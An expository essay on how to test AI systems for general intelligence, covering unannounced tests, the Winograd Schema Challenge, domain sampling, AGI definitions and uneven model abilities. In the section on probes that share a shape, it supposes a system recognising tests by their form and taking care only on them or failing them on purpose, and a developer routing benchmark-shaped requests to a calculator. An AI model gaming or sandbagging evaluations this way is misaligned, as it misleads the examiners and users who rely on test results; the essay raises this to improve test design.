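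Examiners can reduce the deception by announcing that there will be tests without saying which interactions are tests. The Delhi health-care providers had agreed to visits from actors but did not know which patients they were. A developer could tell a system, truthfully, that a small share of its requests are tests, which would not help it pick them out. The same announcement would do more damage to Pantsar's test, because members who knew that a machine might join would start looking for it.

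## When the tested behaviour is narrow

The answer to a question that tests one skill is evidence about that skill and little else, even if the question is perfectly disguised and sent at a random moment. A chess program given a position without warning will find the same move as it would in a championship. A thousand such positions would establish that it plays reliably, but not whether it could do other tasks, such as planning a holiday.

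An unannounced test can expose a system that needs warning to do well, such as one whose developer adds computing power on test days. A narrow system that really has the tested skill is no more likely to fail an unannounced test than an announced one, because the skill is always available. IBM's Watson had never seen the clues it answered on *Jeopardy!*, and it would presumably have answered them just as well if someone had slipped them in among other work. Leaving a test unannounced makes a pass better evidence of general intelligence only if it makes narrow systems fail more often.

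### A test of common sense

The best-documented example of a narrow test meant to reveal something broad is the Winograd Schema Challenge, which the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2010 as an improvement on the Turing test. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues recount its history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022). Some of them helped create the test, and Kocijan helped beat it.

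In the best-known question, a trophy does not fit in a suitcase "because it is too large", and the system has to say whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase. Changing "large" to "small" changes the answer. Each schema is a pair of sentences like this, and the examiner picks one at random, so a simple rule such as choosing the nearest noun will be right only half the time. People get about 95% right, usually without noticing that the sentence is ambiguous.

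The designers expected the test to reveal common sense, because people seem to need it to answer the questions. The trophy question requires knowing how objects fit into containers. Another, about a man who acts as though a friend had never paid for his college education, requires knowing about gratitude. The designers believed that a system with this knowledge would know a good deal more and have a way to learn the rest. They also hoped it could act intelligently in general.

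Others doubted this from the start. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the schemas, that the challenge would produce clever techniques for solving it but no progress on understanding. He called it one type of example among thousands. The language researcher Ed Hovy predicted that a smart graduate student could solve it with the right resources.

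The organisers held the challenge as a contest only once, in 2016, using 60 pronoun problems. Most of the six entries relied on knowledge that their developers had coded by hand, and it covered only what the published examples required. These systems did no better than chance on new problems, so hiding the questions was enough to make narrow preparation fail in this contest. The best entry scored 58%.

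Three years later, researchers took language models and trained them further on Winograd-style problems. Kocijan and colleagues reached 72.5% on the standard set of 273 sentences in May 2019, and another group had reached 90.1% by November. Between those two results, a third group scored 89.0% on a version whose test questions came from an unpublished collection. The models had learned how to handle this kind of question, so they did well on new questions of the same kind. Testing them at unexpected times would not have lowered their scores.

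### What the winners lacked

In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested one of these models, RoBERTa-large, after training it on WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 similar questions written by paid online workers. The model answered 89.7% of the original sentences correctly. Its score fell to 79.4% when it got credit only for answering both sentences of a pair correctly.

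They then cut the sentences down to fragments such as "because it is too large", from which a person could only guess the answer. The model still chose the right answer 64.9% of the time, so some of the questions must have contained clues unrelated to understanding the situation. But the model had also learned something real about these sentences, since those 15 points above chance do not account for all of its success, and its 79.4% on pairs is far above the 25% that guessing would give.

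Elazar and colleagues tested how much of that came from the extra training by rewriting the questions so that models could attempt them without training on Winograd problems. Under the stricter scoring, every model they tried did about as well as chance. The rewritten format may have been harder for the models, but the result suggests that much of the skill was specific to the task.

Kocijan and colleagues add that models that picked the right answer often could not pick the right explanation for it. A model might in effect use the fact that small objects fit into large containers to interpret a pronoun, but be unable to use it for anything else, such as planning how to load a box. Today's leading models can both explain the trophy sentence and plan how to load the box. A score of 90% could therefore come from a narrow system in 2019 or a far more general one now.

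Kocijan and colleagues say the mistake was to assume that a machine must solve a problem the way people do. They had also decided not to ask for explanations, because nobody had a clear way to grade them. They now doubt that any set of small questions of one type can test common sense. They suggest longer tasks, such as answering open questions about a whole document or following instructions for an unfamiliar job, although these are harder to grade.

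### Counting domains instead of questions

To measure breadth, an examiner has to sample domains, meaning different areas of ability. Suppose a system is competent in a share g of all domains, and the examiner picks k of them at random. The chance that the system passes in every one is

P(passes all k) = gᵏ

| Share of domains in which the system is competent | Passes all of 5 | Passes all of 10 | Passes all of 29 |
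|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | under 0.001% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 4.7% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 75% |

A system that is competent in 90% of domains has a better than even chance of passing in all five domains chosen at random for a test. Ruling out a share of 90% or less at the 95% confidence level requires passes in 29 out of 29 domains, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05.

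This assumes that the test in each domain reliably shows whether the system can handle that domain. If the test is a single question with two options, like a Winograd question, a system that knows nothing about the domain will pass half the time by guessing. A system that can handle 90% of domains then passes each test with a probability of 0.95, and the examiner needs 59 domains instead of 29.

Extra questions from the same domain are a poor substitute for extra domains, because their results tend to agree. A system that can answer one question about fractions can probably answer the next. If ρ is the correlation between the results of two questions from one domain, n questions from that domain tell the examiner as much about the system's average ability across all domains as this number of independent questions:

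n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If answers to questions in the same domain have a correlation of 0.3, ten questions give as much information as 2.7 independent ones, and 1,000 give as much as 3.3. Adding more questions cannot raise this above 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Ten questions in each of 29 domains, only 290 in total, would give as much information as about 78 independent ones.

Some researchers complained that the Winograd collection was too small. Kocijan and colleagues replied that 100 schemas are enough to distinguish a system that guesses from one that resolves pronouns as well as people do. But 100 schemas are far too few to cover common sense. The existing ones deal with physical and social situations but hardly touch farming or needlework, and only one involves reasoning about what somebody knows of another person's beliefs. If all such questions count as one domain with a correlation of 0.3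 between them, enlarging the collection from 273 questions to WinoGrande's 44,000 raises the equivalent number of independent questions from 3.31 to 3.33.

### Who decides what counts as a domain

The formula gᵏ assumes that domains are drawn at random from a list, but there is no agreed list. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its list from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used model of human mental abilities. The paper defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and names ten equally weighted domains, including mathematics, working memory, visual processing and speed.

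*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) also lists ten abilities, but a different ten. Its list includes attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), but not mathematics. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, call the list a starting point and not a definitive account.

For the economic benchmark GDPx, Kan and colleagues chose eleven fields in which they expect advanced AI to matter most, including chip design and quantitative trading. They deliberately left out government and real estate, and they consider it a mistake to choose fields by their share of the economy.

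How an examiner divides abilities into domains can change the result a good deal. If mathematics is one of ten domains, a system that can do only mathematics is competent in 10% of them. Hendrycks and colleagues divide mathematics into arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. If an examiner counted those five as separate domains and left the other nine whole, the same system would be competent in 5 of 14, or 36%. A result such as "competent in over 90% of domains" is therefore meaningful only with the list of domains.

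A published list also helps developers prepare. Hawkins (2025), in *Improving AGI Evaluation*, suggests holding back whole groups of material from training, a common practice in commercial data science. For example, a developer could remove everything written about one subject in one language, then ask the system for a textbook on that subject in that language. This tests a bigger step from the training data than a new question of a familiar kind. But it requires control over that data, which outside examiners seldom have, and somebody still has to choose the groups.

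### No domains of stupidity

Armstrong made two proposals for testing breadth. One was to test a system outside the skill it was trained for, such as by asking a chatbot to do calculus, a music program to chat and a calculus program to write music. This suited the specialised programs of 2013. It is harder to apply to a language model whose training text covers calculus, music and almost everything else, because the examiner first has to find something the training left out.

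In *General intelligence test*, Armstrong defined a general intelligence as one that does not perform stupidly in a new environment. The usual definition is performing well in most environments, which leads an examiner to collect successes. An examiner using Armstrong's definition looks for a bad failure instead. He did not ask for success everywhere, because mathematicians have proved that no method can do well in every possible environment, since someone can always design one where a given method does badly.

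His readers objected that no human masters everything. One wrote that an average mathematician cannot compose music and an average musician cannot do calculus, so the criterion might imply that humans are not generally intelligent. A person who is competent in 80% of domains has about one chance in 650 of passing in all 29 randomly chosen ones, which supports the objection.

Armstrong replied by lowering the standard. The machine must not be extremely stupid in any area where humans have at least minimal competence. It should be able to follow directions to a shop, for example, but would not have to write a symphony. This answers much of the objection and gives the examiner a rule for choosing which domains to test, but it doesn't specify how bad a performance must be to count as stupid. One reader proposed calling a machine stupid if it fails to achieve a substantial part of its explicit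 goals, which would make the standard depend on the goals the examiner sets.

Another reader pointed out that a developer could attach a ball-catching program to a system that is good with language. Armstrong thought the system's origin therefore mattered, because an examiner could be sure of its generality only if it had developed its skills without such attachments. The reader answered that people also rely on specialised machinery, for example to see and move. That seems fair, but attachments can cover only the tasks that a developer foresaw, so a domain that nobody foresaw would test the system's general ability with or without them.

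### Averages and weakest points

A battery, or set of tests of many abilities, comes closer to Armstrong's criterion than any single test. On one such battery, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 an overall score of 27% and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, 58%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 70% for reasoning, 30% for speed, and zero for storing new information in long-term memory.

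An average lets strengths make up for weaknesses. A system could score 90% with perfect results in nine domains and a zero in the tenth. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, therefore replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

AGIₚ = ((1/n) × Σ sᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

The sᵢ are the scores in n domains, and p controls how far a good score can make up for a bad one. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. Lower values of p penalise uneven scores more, and as p falls without limit, the result approaches the system's lowest score. That limit expresses "no domains of stupidity" as a formula, and GPT-5 would score 0% on it.

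Fourati considers the extreme too severe to be useful, because the total would change only when the weakest domain improved. Fourati recommends averaging the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. By this measure, GPT-5 falls from 58% to 24% and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%.

The size of that fall depends heavily on GPT-5's zero for memory storage. At p = 0, where the formula becomes the geometric mean, GPT-5 scores 16%. Fourati replaced the zero with a tiny positive number, because otherwise the geometric mean would be zero. If the replacement had been 1%, GPT-5 would have scored 39%. Raising memory storage to 30% would add only three points to the ordinary average but lift the geometric mean to 55%. The separate scores are therefore more informative than any total.

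Burnell and colleagues propose reporting such a profile, with each ability given as a percentile within a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They would use private tasks in varied formats and test the whole system, including its tools. A model that can save notes between conversations might then do better on memory than the same model without that tool.

One of their milestones is a system that beats the human median in all ten abilities. Most people would not reach this milestone. If the abilities were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would be above the median in all ten. People who are good at one tend to be good at others, which raises the share, but it must still be well under half. The milestone is stricter than Armstrong's criterion, because a person below the median in attention is not stupid in his sense.

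### How uneven current models are

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) applies the well-educated-adult standard strictly and concludes that the models of 2025 did not meet it, because the standard requires parity in every ability. Models have improved a great deal since then, but their abilities are still uneven.

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) reports estimates of eight abilities for several systems. Factual memory, language and social understanding were among the strongest, while planning actions, reasoning about means to an end and keeping track of objects out of sight were among the weakest. The order was much the same for every system, although the overall level differed. Testing these systems only with conversation would have sampled mostly their strengths.

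The contrast is sharper between difficult mathematics and office work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the fourth tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The model scored 65% on the tasks that Hong and colleagues took from their own office. The two percentages are on different scales, but Epoch's staff do the office tasks regularly, and few of them could solve the mathematics problems.

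Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, describes Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as almost an AGI, which he defines as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. He finds that it is still well behind people in important parts of many tasks. These gaps are harder to describe now that they no longer consist of simple errors or invented facts. They are presumably also harder to catch with a short question that has one right answer.

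Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think earned a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a test of reading analog clocks was right 50.1% of the time. People are right 90.1% of the time, according to UNU, the United Nations University. These results are old, and the two may come from different models, so they are weaker evidence of unevenness within one system than the office tasks are.

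Whether a weakness counts can depend on which domains a definition of general intelligence includes. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites the AI Index's finding that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. Clearing a table is well within minimal human competence, so Armstrong's criterion seems to include it. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills because they want to measure the mind and not the body, and Mollick's definition covers only work on a computer.

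### Probes that share a shape

An examiner who keeps sending the same kind of probe gives the developer, and perhaps the system, a chance to learn what the probes look like. For example, an examiner might check a shopping assistant's arithmetic by always asking for the total of five prices in the same wording. The developer could send every request with that wording to a calculator. The assistant would then answer every probe correctly while still giving wrong totals to customers who pasted in untidy receipts.

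Training can produce a similar result without any such plan. In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) reworded WinoGrande questions so that the missing word came at the end of the sentence. All ten of the open models they compared did worse on the new versions. Llama 2's largest model, for example, dropped from 78% to 70%, although the meaning had not changed. The researchers found that memorised questions made very little difference, which suggests that the form of the questions caused the drop. But some of the drop may come from a change in scoring that the rewording required. The original method compared how likely the rest of the sentence was after each option, and the new one compared how likely the options themselves were.

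A system can also recognise a test by its form. A single request to add five prices looks ordinary, but a system that remembers its earlier work might notice that the same request keeps coming from different customers, even at random times. It could then take special care only on the tests, or fail them on purpose.

Examiners can reduce the problem by varying the wording, numbers and format, and by giving credit only when a system gets every version of a question right. A system that guesses afresh each time between two options has a 50% chance of getting one version right and a 3% chance of getting all five right. Careful writing also helps. WinoGrande's makers gave their writers random topics to avoid repetition and filtered out questions that contained statistical clues. When Elazar and colleagues tried their sentence fragments on WinoGrande, the model scored 53.1%, close to guessing.

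### Narrow probes for narrow claims

Kocijan and colleagues say the schemas were meant to test programs whose makers claimed to have solved pronoun reference. A narrow test suits a claim this narrow. If the claim is about ordinary use, the test should also be unannounced.

Suppose the makers of the shopping assistant say that it adds up customers' receipts correctly 99% of the time. An examiner could place 300 varied receipts, as untidy as the ones customers send, among randomly chosen requests. If the claim is true, about three totals should be wrong, and ten or more would be wrong only about once in 1,000 such checks. A public arithmetic benchmark could not establish whether the claim is true, because the company might handle benchmark questions differently. A battery could not do so either, because a fault with receipts would hardly affect an average over ten abilities. Burnell and colleagues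 likewise think that tests of general abilities cannot replace testing a system on the work it will do.

Narrow probes can also refute a broad claim, though they can barely support one. If a company says that its system is at least minimally competent at everything ordinary adults do on a computer, repeated failure to add up receipts disproves the claim, provided that ordinary adults pass the same probes and the system was trying. If the system passes, the examiner has checked only one domain, and at least 28 remain.

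An examiner who searches long enough will probably find something that any AI system, or any person, does badly. In a fair comparison, the examiner would search just as hard for people's weaknesses. Otherwise a list of a model's odd failures may reflect the examiner's persistence more than the model's lack of general intelligence.
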